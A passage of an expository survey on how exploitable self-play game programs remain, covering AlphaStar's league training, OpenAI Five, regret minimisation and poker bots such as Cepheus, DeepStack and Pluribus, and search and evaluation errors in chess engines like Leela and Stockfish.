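| Opponents in training | Test Elo | Worst win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
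| Past versions, weighted toward the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (naive self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play came within 21 points of the best method on average strength, but its agent lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. A rating list would have missed nearly all of this difference. Adding main exploiters to the half-and-half method raised its Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The same additions raised the score from 6 per cent to 35 and then 62 per cent on a measure that compares whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players.

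Human data mattered even more. Without it, the half-and-half method reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 603 for the game's built-in elite bot. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a learner that has mastered ground units. It loses more when it builds aircraft and uses them badly, so training steers it away from aircraft before it learns to use them well. Exploiters can only expose the main agents to strategies that some agent in the league has found, and in StarCraft many of those came from people.

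The final version of AlphaStar played 30 anonymous games with each race on the game's public server and won 61 of the 90. Its ratings put it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players, but that doesn't mean it surpassed the best professionals. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how it would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to find its faults. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier and less restricted version, said he could still see weaknesses in the later one.

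In the league's internal results, the equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players, so the main agents were apparently not cycling through the same strategies. Main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign of growing robustness. But each exploiter restarted from the same imitation network and had limited time, so some weaknesses may have remained and just become too hard to find in that time.

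### The public against OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a battle game between teams of five. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, learned it through self-play with a restricted choice of characters and beat a professional team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the program's early habit of seeking large group fights. The program won quickly if a fight went well, but fell far behind if the enemy avoided fighting early on.

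OpenAI opened the trained program to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019 to find out whether people could consistently exploit it. The program won 7,215 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. The humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent.

So there was no easy trick that anyone could copy. The test is weaker evidence against hard tricks. At least one team won more than once, and Czarnecki and colleagues cite exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five as an example of the weaknesses this kind of training can leave. People also had only four days to search by hand, while AlphaStar's exploiters had billions of training steps.

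### Tests with newly trained exploiters

Savcı's experiments come closer to a direct test of the view, because they compare games where naive self-play seems to cycle with one where it doesn't. Instead of a league, Savcı uses a single learner and penalizes it for straying from a reference policy. With a fixed reference, the learner settles near the equilibrium but not on it. Letting the reference move with the learner removes this bias. The Stratego program DeepNash does this by replacing the reference with a new snapshot at intervals, while Savcı uses a running average of the learner's past policies. In the disc game, a pull toward the running average would bend the learner's circle inward.

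For four board games, Savcı trained agents with each method, froze them, and trained a new exploiter against each one. The table gives the exploiter's win rate, so lower is better. Animal Shogi is a version of shogi on a 3×4 board, and in Hex each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

| Game | Naive self-play | Fictitious play | Fixed reference | Snapshot | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
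| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 76% | 44% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 92% | 67% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 87% | 52% | 43% |
| Hex, 11×11 | 93% | 96% | 96% | 89% | 92% |

In Connect Four and Othello, naive self-play remained highly exploitable throughout training, and both moving references helped a lot. In Animal Shogi, an exploiter's win rate against naive self-play fell steadily, from 52 per cent to 35 and then 28. The penalty only hurt there. The naive agent was the hardest to exploit and beat the running-average agent in 59 per cent of 2,048 games. The cycle view predicts this, since a remedy for cycles should be useless when the learner isn't cycling.

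But a flat curve is weak evidence of cycling, because a learner that was simply stuck would produce the same curve. That appears to have happened in Hex, where Savcı gave the agents ten times as much training and the exploiter still won about nine games in ten against every one of them. Savcı blames the learner, which has no search and may be too weak for a board that size. That is plausible, but it means Connect Four and Othello need a better diagnosis too. Playing each version against its ancestors, as Vinyals and colleagues did, would distinguish a learner that forgets from one that never learned.

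Fighting games are a harder test for league training and PSRO because their basic moves form a cycle in which attacks beat throws, throws beat blocks and blocks beat attacks. Zihan Ding's 2026 Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, reports Street Fighter experiments in which newly trained exploiters beat every agent, including those trained with league and PSRO methods. The experiments presumably used far less computing power than AlphaStar, so the populations may have been too small to cover the game's range of strategies. Still, training against a varied population evidently isn't enough to remove exploitable weaknesses.

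### Gaps without visible cycles

The view explains forgetting well. It correctly predicts that an agent trained by naive self-play in StarCraft will lose to earlier versions of itself, that training against a mixture of old opponents will prevent this, and that similar training can be pointless in a game like Animal Shogi.

This view is much less useful when a learner improves steadily, beats all its ancestors and still has a blind spot. Old versions don't help then, because none of them played the strategy that exposes the blind spot. We can always call this a cycle with a missing member. In Go, the strongest programs beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversaries, and the adversaries beat the programs, but this cycle became visible only after researchers had built the adversaries. Before then, a table of results among a program's own versions could have looked like a simple ranking with no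 cycles.

A dedicated exploiter could in principle add the missing strategy to the population. But it would have to discover that strategy first, and it may lose every game in its early attempts, much as a StarCraft learner does when it first tries aircraft. Superbackgames pose a similar difficulty in backgammon.

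## The view that only training toward an equilibrium gives assurance: poker

An exploiter in a training population helps only if it finds the missing strategy. The third view holds that assurance requires a method that compares every action at every decision with what the learner did there, and keeps adjusting until no alternative would have done noticeably better. The result approaches a Nash equilibrium, which limits how much any opponent can win. Poker is the best place to test this view because researchers developed such methods to handle its hidden cards, and they have measured the worst-case loss exactly in one full-sized version of the game.

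The programs in this section play Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up, three after the first round of betting and one after each of the next two. In each of the four betting rounds, players fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise. Heads-up means two people play. In limit hold'em the rules fix the bet sizes, while in no-limit a player can bet any number of their chips. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). The big blind is a forced bet at the start of the hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, and a professional hopes to win at least 50.

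### Why the right play depends on the rest of the game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on, and player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

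If player 2 always guesses heads, player 1 sells when the coin lands heads, plays on when it lands tails, and makes $0.75 on average. If player 2 always guesses tails, player 1 makes $0.25 on average. Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25 per cent of the time. Playing on is then worth $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so player 1 averages zero.

If the sale prices are swapped, so that tails earns $0.50 and heads costs $0.50, player 2 should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, even though the guessing stage hasn't changed. Player 2 therefore needs to know what player 1 could have got by selling to work out the best guess, whereas a chess program can work out the best move from the current position alone.

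### Regret matching

A simple learning rule called regret matching finds such mixtures. A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have won, in total, by choosing that action in every round so far. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, the player chooses each action with equal probability.

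The earlier version of rock-paper-scissors, with double stakes for scissors, has an equilibrium of 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Suppose two players use regret matching and update on average payoffs instead of random draws. They start out identical and stay identical, so each averages zero in every round. The regret an action gains in a round is therefore its payoff against that round's policy. Triples in the table are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

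| Round | Policy | Payoff of each action | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −2 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, +0.33, +0.67 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, +2 | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |
| 5 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | +0.2, −0.8, +1.2 | −1.13, 0.2, 1.87 |

After round 1 only rock has a positive regret, so both players choose rock in round 2. Paper would have beaten it, and by round 4 they always choose paper. The policies change a lot between rounds, and most are easy to exploit. The round 4 policy loses 2 per game to scissors, and the round 5 policy loses 1.2. But the average of all five policies is 33 per cent rock, 52 per cent paper and 15 per cent scissors, which loses only 0.37 per game to its best response, again scissors. This loss equals the largest total regret, 1.87, divided by five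 rounds, because playing scissors against each of the five policies earns the same, on average, as playing it against their mixture.

The rule works because it keeps regret from growing as fast as the number of rounds. Let R⁺(a) be the total regret for action a, or zero if it is negative, and let r(a) be the regret that a gains in the next round. The player chooses actions in proportion to R⁺, so the player's own payoff is the average of the action payoffs with those weights. Gains and losses relative to that average cancel, which means that the sum of R⁺(a) × r(a) over all actions is zero. The sum of the squares of R⁺ therefore rises by at most the sum of r(a)² each round. With A actions and a difference of Δ between the best and worst possible payoffs, that is at most A × Δ². After T rounds no total regret can exceed Δ × √(A × T), so

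average regret ≤ Δ × √A / √T.

This bound holds whatever the opponent does. It covers the worst case and shrinks slowly. With three actions and payoffs from −2 to +2, it guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 only after 480,000 rounds.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker player makes many decisions in sequence, and there are far too many complete policies to keep a regret for each. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, solved this by applying regret matching separately at every information set, meaning a group of game states that a player can't tell apart. A player who holds two kings after a given series of bets is at the same information set whatever the opponent holds. The method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), is a form of self-play:

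1. Start with all regrets at zero, so that both players act at random.
2. At each information set, calculate what each action would earn if both players otherwise kept to their current policies.
3. Subtract what the current policy earns there, multiply by the chance of getting there if the player had tried to, and add the result to the action's regret.
4. Use regret matching to set the policy at each information set for the next round.
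5. Repeat, and at the end return the average of each player's policies.

Suppose chance and the opponent's choices would let a player reach some situation one time in ten, and raising there would have earned 2 chips more than the current policy. The regret for raising grows by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, even if the player never goes there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this keeps the updates going at information sets that players rarely reach.

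That weighting helps CFR find long plans in which every move looks slightly bad, which exploration noise almost never produces. The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, so the last step of such a plan can improve even when the player does not yet take the first. Once the later steps are good enough, the regret for not starting the plan begins to grow. The opponent then meets the plan in training and learns to answer it. The drawback is that CFR has to work through the whole game, or at least sample all of it repeatedly.

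Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret for the entire game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets. With N information sets, this gives

average regret ≤ Δ × N × √A / √T.

The step from regret to exploitability is short. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two players' average policies, and let w be player 1's average winnings over training. If each player's average regret is at most ε, no fixed policy for player 1 could have averaged more than w + ε against player 2's policies. Likewise, no fixed policy for player 2 could have held player 1 below w − ε. Facing a series of policies is equivalent to facing their average, so

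(maximum over x′ of u(x′, ȳ)) − (minimum over y′ of u(x̄, y′)) ≤ 2ε.

The pair's exploitability is half of the left-hand side, so it is at most ε. The guarantee applies to the average policy because the argument doesn't limit how badly the last policy can lose. When CFR computes the average, it weights each round's policy at an information set by how likely the player was to reach that set. A round whose policy always folds a hand immediately therefore adds nothing to the average policy for later decisions with that hand.

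Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on a simplified limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a best response to the resulting policy could win only about two thousandths of a bet per hand. The general bound on regret was still far larger than any possible loss, so the evidence for the policy's quality came from this measurement. They warned that the figure applied only within the simplified game.

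### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

Heads-up limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program Cepheus handled all of them without grouping hands beyond exact symmetries between suits. It used CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regrets to zero after every round, so an action that used to look bad is used again as soon as it helps. The computation ran for 1,579 rounds on 4,800 processor cores, took 68.5 days and filled 10.9 terabytes of disk.

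A best response to the resulting strategy wins 0.986 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game essentially solved because a human lifetime is too short to detect a loss that small. Someone who played the best response for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The outcome of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average would have a margin of error of 1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 big blinds, or about 1 mbb.

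Bowling and colleagues' results complicate the theory, because the average policy they computed was more exploitable than the current one. They discarded the average and kept the current policy, which CFR+ had brought close to equilibrium without averaging, as they had often seen it do in practice. This choice was safe because they could measure how exploitable each policy was by computing the exact best response to it.

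Cepheus, a near-perfect opponent, also made it possible to compare how much older programs lost to it with how much they could have lost. These programs included Hyperborean, the University of Alberta's competition entry, and CFR-BR, the best approximation to an equilibrium before Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) | Loss to a best response (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
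| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008 even though it was exploitable for 235 mbb. Hyperborean played slightly better in 2009 than in 2008 but was much more exploitable, because the new version solved a finer model of the game in separate fragments. So even matches against near-perfect play provide little evidence about the worst case. This strongly supports the view, at least when the computation can cover the whole game.

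### Simplified games and the local best response test

No-limit hold'em with 200 big blinds per player has more than 10^160 decision points, which is too many to solve directly. For years, the best programs instead solved a much smaller model, called an abstraction, that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. During play, the program looks up its hand's group and treats any bet size missing from the model as one of the sizes in it, a step known as translation.

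Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how well the guarantee survives this. Their attacker, local best response, needs access to the program's action probabilities but no training:

1. It starts by treating all hands the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the program would have taken that action with it, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.
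3. For each action of its own, it estimates the winnings on the assumption that nobody bets again after the program's reply.
4. It chooses the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips, there is no bet to match, and the attacker has an even chance of winning. Checking (declining to bet) is worth 50 chips. If the program would fold to a bet of 100 chips 60 per cent of the time, and the attacker would win 30 per cent of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 56 chips, so the attacker bluffs. The attacker's average winnings are a lower bound on how much the program can lose.

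The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the top three programs were within 24 mbb of one another. The last program in the table distinguished every hand but modelled only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets.

| Program | Attacker only folds or calls | Adds pot-sized and all-in bets | Uses up to 56 actions |
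|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| No hand grouping | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs could lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. The attacker's tactics were crude. In the last two columns, it only checked or called until the fourth shared card, because betting earlier tended to make the program fold while the pot was small.

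Most of the competition programs' losses came from grouping hands. Their models almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so the losses in the second column involve little or no translation, yet they make up most of the total. A program that groups two hands together has to play them the same way even when one should call and the other fold. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect in a shortened no-limit game with about 55 million distinct card situations for each series of bets. A policy built with 200 groups could lose 685 mbb, and one built with 20,000 groups could still lose 346 mbb.

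Bet sizes outside a program's model can do similar damage on their own. Against the program without hand grouping, the attacker lost money until it used such bets, and then it won 2,403 mbb. A program might, for example, treat a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized bet. Calling a pot-sized bet breaks even with about a 33 per cent chance of winning, but calling a bet of twice the pot requires 40 per cent. If the program calls the larger bet with a hand that wins 35 per cent of the time, it loses a quarter of the pot on average. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the weakness of no-limit programs in general to such translation, which fits this case better than it fits the competition programs.

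All these programs were trained toward an equilibrium, and most came close to one in their models of the game, but they had blind spots wherever the real game differed from the model. This is the strongest evidence against a loose version of the view, which holds that training toward an equilibrium is enough to give assurance.

### Solving subgames during play

The remedy is to recalculate during the hand, using the actual cards and bets. A program first solves a coarse model to produce what Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint. When the hand reaches a later stage, the program solves the rest of the hand, called the subgame, in finer detail.

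The obvious method, known as unsafe subgame solving, assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to that point. In Coin Toss, suppose the blueprint has player 1 play on with three-quarters of heads and half of tails. The coin is then heads 60 per cent of the time when player 1 plays on, so a solver that covers only the guessing stage will always guess heads. Player 1 can then sell heads and play on only with tails, which earns $0.75 on average. Player 2 would have lost only $0.50 on average by keeping to the blueprint in Brown and Sandholm's example, which guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits $1.

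A safe method lets player 1 choose, at the start of the subgame, between entering it and taking what the same coin would have earned against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Always guessing heads would let player 1 earn $1 with tails, more than the $0.50 alternative, so the solver rejects it. The blueprint itself keeps player 1 to these amounts, so a solution always exists, and it is never more exploitable than the blueprint. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still builds on this guarantee.

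Brown and Sandholm measured the exploitability, in mbb, of several methods in another shortened no-limit game, starting from blueprints with different numbers of hand groups.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Safe solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Their best method | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

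Unsafe solving usually helped a lot, but in one case it made a good blueprint almost ten times worse. The paper's best method replaces the blueprint's values with estimates of what the opponent would earn under optimal play. It gives up the strict guarantee, and its results depend on how accurate the estimates are.

The same idea handles bets that are missing from the program's model. When the opponent makes one, the program adds it to the model and solves the subgame that follows, and it repeats this for each later bet the model lacks. Brown and Sandholm tested this in a game where one player could bet three-quarters of the pot and the other player's model didn't include that size. The second player could lose 1,465 mbb with translation and 119 mbb with their best version of nested subgame solving.

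### DeepStack and Libratus against professionals

DeepStack solves a new subgame at every decision instead of using a blueprint. Between decisions, it keeps track of the probability that it would hold each hand given its play so far, and how much the opponent could expect to earn with each of theirs (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). It looks ahead to the end of the betting round, where a neural network estimates the value of every possible hand for both players.

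The network learned from millions of random poker situations that a solver had already solved. Moravčík and colleagues deliberately included unlikely mixtures of hands, since CFR may encounter these before it reaches a solution. This addresses coverage directly, whereas TD-Gammon relied on dice for it. They also prove that if the network's errors are below ε and DeepStack runs T rounds of CFR for each decision, exploitability is less than k₁ × ε + k₂ / √T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

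In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won 492 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, or 486 after a correction that removes much of the luck. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. DeepStack won an estimated 394 mbb per hand against these players and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The local best response attacker, which had won thousands of mbb per hand from the competition programs, lost more than 350 to DeepStack in every setting.

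That result is encouraging, but the attacker can miss weaknesses. When restricted to the modelled bets, the attacker lost 536 mbb to the program without hand grouping, although a true best response under the same restriction would have won 90 mbb. DeepStack's exact exploitability is still unknown.

Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus faced stronger opponents. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four top specialists, who split $200,000 according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand, at 99.98 per cent statistical significance. It followed a blueprint for the first two betting rounds, then used nested subgame solving from the start of the third round and again after each later opponent bet. The specialists had a reasonable chance to find an easy exploit in that time. But Polaris had also beaten professionals, so the result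 doesn't put an upper bound on how much a best response could win against Libratus.

### Pluribus and games with more than two players

The guarantee depends on one player's loss being the other's gain. With three or more players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees a player a minimum result. Suppose three people each choose A or B, and anyone who is alone in their choice pays one chip to each of the others. Everyone choosing A is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose two chips. But a player who sticks to A loses two chips every game if the others both choose B. Choosing randomly between A and B doesn't help much, because two opponents who know the player's policy and coordinate against it can always take at least one chip per game on average.

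Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* nevertheless presents Pluribus, a program that beat top professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments. In the first, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. In the second, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

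Pluribus won about 48 mbb per hand in the second experiment, with a standard error of 25. Facebook, which helped to create it, reports that professionals consider the margin decisive. But the margin is slightly less than two standard errors from zero, which makes it much weaker statistically than the heads-up results. It is evidence that Pluribus wins on average against the players it faced. No theoretical guarantee limits its losses to opponents who work together, and these results don't establish a limit either.

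### Changed rules and weak opponents

Even with two players, the guarantee applies only to the game that the program solved. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker that removes some of a player's legal actions before each decision. In the largest of several small poker games, with 5,531 information sets for the player, the attacker raised a neural-network learner's loss from 0.09 to 3.00 per hand. The learner lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random. Kujur notes that CFR assumes a fixed game tree, so a CFR policy would need retraining on the altered game. The experiments didn't attack a CFR player, and some loss is unavoidable when a player's best actions disappear. But they illustrate the same limit that the no-limit programs ran into when opponents used bets missing from the programs' models.

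Equilibrium play also gives up profit. In the rock-paper-scissors game above, it only breaks even against a player who always picks rock, while always picking paper would win every time. It can still profit in poker, because many mistakes lose money even against a player who makes no attempt to exploit them. On a public website, Cepheus won 225 mbb from the weakest fifth of its regular visitors and 87 mbb from the strongest fifth.

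A program that adapts can win more. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to use the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. At Leduc poker it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from a set of weak players, compared with about 0.5 for a similar agent trained only by league self-play, and it did no worse against equilibrium opponents. Leduc is a toy game, however, and the weak players never changed their policies. A real opponent could fake a weakness for a few hundred hands and then exploit the agent's adjustment, just as scissors beats a player who has switched to constant paper.

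## The view that search during play covers the network's errors: chess

A chess program, unlike a poker program, can work out its move from the current position alone. The fourth view holds that search during the game can therefore make up for a self-taught network's errors. Chess suits this approach well because most serious errors lose material or allow checkmate within a few moves. A program that searches that far reaches positions where even a crude evaluation shows the damage.

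### How much a little search repairs

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, on 10,000 puzzles. The older network solved 82.1 per cent when it played its top-rated move, and 92.5 per cent when it evaluated the position after every legal move and chose the best. The newer network improved from 93.5 to 97.2 per cent in the same way. Looking one move ahead thus removed more than half of each network's failures. A full search adds far more. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) put AlphaZero's network alone about 1,000 Elo points below the complete program.

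Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how errors shrink as search grows. An engine's evaluation assumes best play, so it should barely change after the engine plays the move it recommends. They checked this for Leela on 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. The evaluations range from −1 to +1.

| Positions searched | Change above 0.05 | Change above 0.25 | Change above 0.5 |
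|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% |

Searching 100 positions removes about 95 per cent of the changes above 0.25. An eightfold increase in search, from 400 to 3,200 positions, cuts their number nearly sevenfold. If that rate held for another thousandfold increase, only about one position in two million would still show such a change. This is the best argument for the view, but it assumes that the remaining errors are of the same kind as those the search has already removed.

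### AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish

AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 in a 100-game match in 2017, with 28 wins and 72 draws. That version of Stockfish used a handwritten evaluation function. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network and is now the strongest chess engine.

The main contest between chess engines is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Stockfish won the Season 29 final, played between January and April 2026, by 59 to 41 against a newcomer called Reckless. This was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela had been runner-up in the previous six finals but did not reach this one, though it has beaten Stockfish in shorter TCEC events, including the final of the eleventh TCEC Cup. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, according to its release notes.

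Leela learned from its own games, but its recent progress has come more from network design than from further self-play. Monroe and colleagues trained the newer network on a fixed collection of self-play games from April 2024, keeping only those played after the program's strength had levelled off. The developers later put BT4, their strongest published transformer design, back into the self-play loop. Every attempt only regained the previous strength, according to an update reposted by Jung (2026) in *Lc0 Status Update*.

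Stockfish depends indirectly on self-play. Its developers trained Stockfish 14's network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. By version 18, they could train on more than 100 billion Leela positions. But human programmers write Stockfish's search and test over 10,000 possible improvements a year. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, is therefore poor evidence for what self-play achieves alone. Errors in Leela's evaluations could also carry over into Stockfish's network.

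### Long-range errors and the move to transformers

AlphaZero and the early Leela networks were convolutional. At each step, such a network combines the information about each square with that of the adjacent squares. Information about a piece on h8 therefore needs at least seven steps to reach a1, in the opposite corner, although a bishop can cross the same diagonal in one move. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* reports that these networks often missed ideas involving distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) notes that AlphaZero's developers had warned that convolutions might suit chess less well than Go, where long-range interactions matter less.

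A transformer lets each square use information from every other square in a single step. Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and computes how much weight it should give to each of the others. It also adjusts these weights to the chess position, so the link between two distant squares can be strong on an open board and weak when pawns block the way. Some parts of the trained network attend mainly to squares a rook's move away, and others to squares a knight's move away.

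In tests by Monroe and colleagues, the newer network was 278 Elo points stronger than the older convolutional one when each played its top-rated move without search. Inside the full engine, the advantage was a little over 100 points. Search apparently makes up for much of the difference, although draws between strong engines also shrink Elo gaps. But ordinary search did not completely correct the older network's long-range errors. The remaining gap is more than twice what Stockfish gained in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17.

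### Different evaluations of equivalent positions

Fluri and colleagues also looked for errors that a beginner could recognise without knowing the best move. The evaluation should stay the same if the two players' positions are swapped, or if a board with no pawns or castling rights is rotated. It should also stay the same after a forced move, since the player has no choice.

Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation. Rotating or reflecting the board changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 positions, or about 180 cases. Playing a forced move did so in about 0.01 per cent of 400,000 positions, and swapping the players did so in fewer still. In one failure of the recommended-move test, taken from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. Its estimate fell to zero after the move.

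Fluri and colleagues found more failures when they searched for them deliberately. They started with 1,000 random positions, kept those that produced the largest inconsistencies, and repeatedly combined and altered them. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, the evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the boards examined, compared with 0.05 per cent for random sampling. But the positions were artificial, with no pawns and the same four pieces on each side, including the king, and few real games would reach anything like them.

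Their comparison of two versions of Stockfish 15.1 supports the view that search matters more than the evaluation. They gave each version enough search to match Leela's strength, which took 81,000 positions with the neural network and 4.1 million with the older handwritten evaluation. The handwritten version was more consistent. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after 1.6 per cent of recommended moves, compared with 5.1 per cent for the neural version. When they cut the handwritten version's search to 81,000 positions, its rate rose to 4.4 per cent. On rotated boards, the same cut raised its rate from 1.2 to 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the neural version.

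### Endgame tables and fortresses

Programmers have calculated the perfect result for positions with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, by working backwards from the end of the game. Researchers can use these endgame tables to grade an engine. The engine can also consult them during its search, so an error in its network does no harm once a line reaches a listed position. The tables don't cover positions with eight or more pieces. One of the puzzles collected by Zahavy and colleagues, a study from 1916, has eight: two kings, a black pawn and five white bishops that all move on dark squares. White can force checkmate, but the sequence is long and engines miss it.

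Fortresses are harder to settle by calculation. In a fortress, the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't make progress despite its extra material. In a famous example by the mathematician Roger Penrose, White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But the pawns trap Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares. A person can see this by noticing that nothing can change, whereas a search has to work through thousands of harmless bishop moves.

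Zahavy and colleagues compared AlphaZero at two levels of search with a diverse team of AlphaZero players and with Stockfish 15. Each program had to evaluate positions correctly in the Penrose set and find good moves in the other sets. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero, 1 million simulations | AlphaZero, 100 million | Team, 100 million per player | Stockfish 15, 20 minutes |
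|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess | 560 | 86 | 94 | 98 | 99.9 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 32 | 66 | 78 | 88 |
| Challenge | 15 | 29 | 30 | 42 | 51 |
| Penrose | 53 | 41 | 45 | 50 | 57 |

A hundred times as much search doubled AlphaZero's score on Hard Talkchess, a collection of difficult positions from computer-chess enthusiasts. It added only four points on the Penrose set and one on the Challenge set, where many solutions involve building a fortress. These small gains are the main evidence against extrapolating from the steady improvement on ordinary middle-game positions. Stockfish benefited more from extra search, and its Penrose score rose from 42 per cent at two minutes per move to 57 per cent at twenty. Crystal, a variant of Stockfish with hand-written fortress detection, scored 54 per cent at two minutes.

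The network can learn to handle these positions, but ordinary self-play gives it too little practice on them. Zahavy and colleagues retrained a smaller-scale version of AlphaZero, starting half of its games from the puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 4 to 96 per cent. A version trained on 36 randomly chosen positions from the set solved 88 per cent of the other 17. But when the researchers held back the original Penrose position and all its variants, the network solved only 12 per cent of those, so practice on one type of fortress evidently taught it little about another.

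### A diverse team of AlphaZero players

Several self-taught players with different habits might cover one another's blind spots. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten players within a single network, with an extra input that selected which one it played as. One player was rewarded only for results. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from their most similar teammate. That extra reward fell to zero once the difference reached a set size, leaving only the reward for results. Together, the ten players played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

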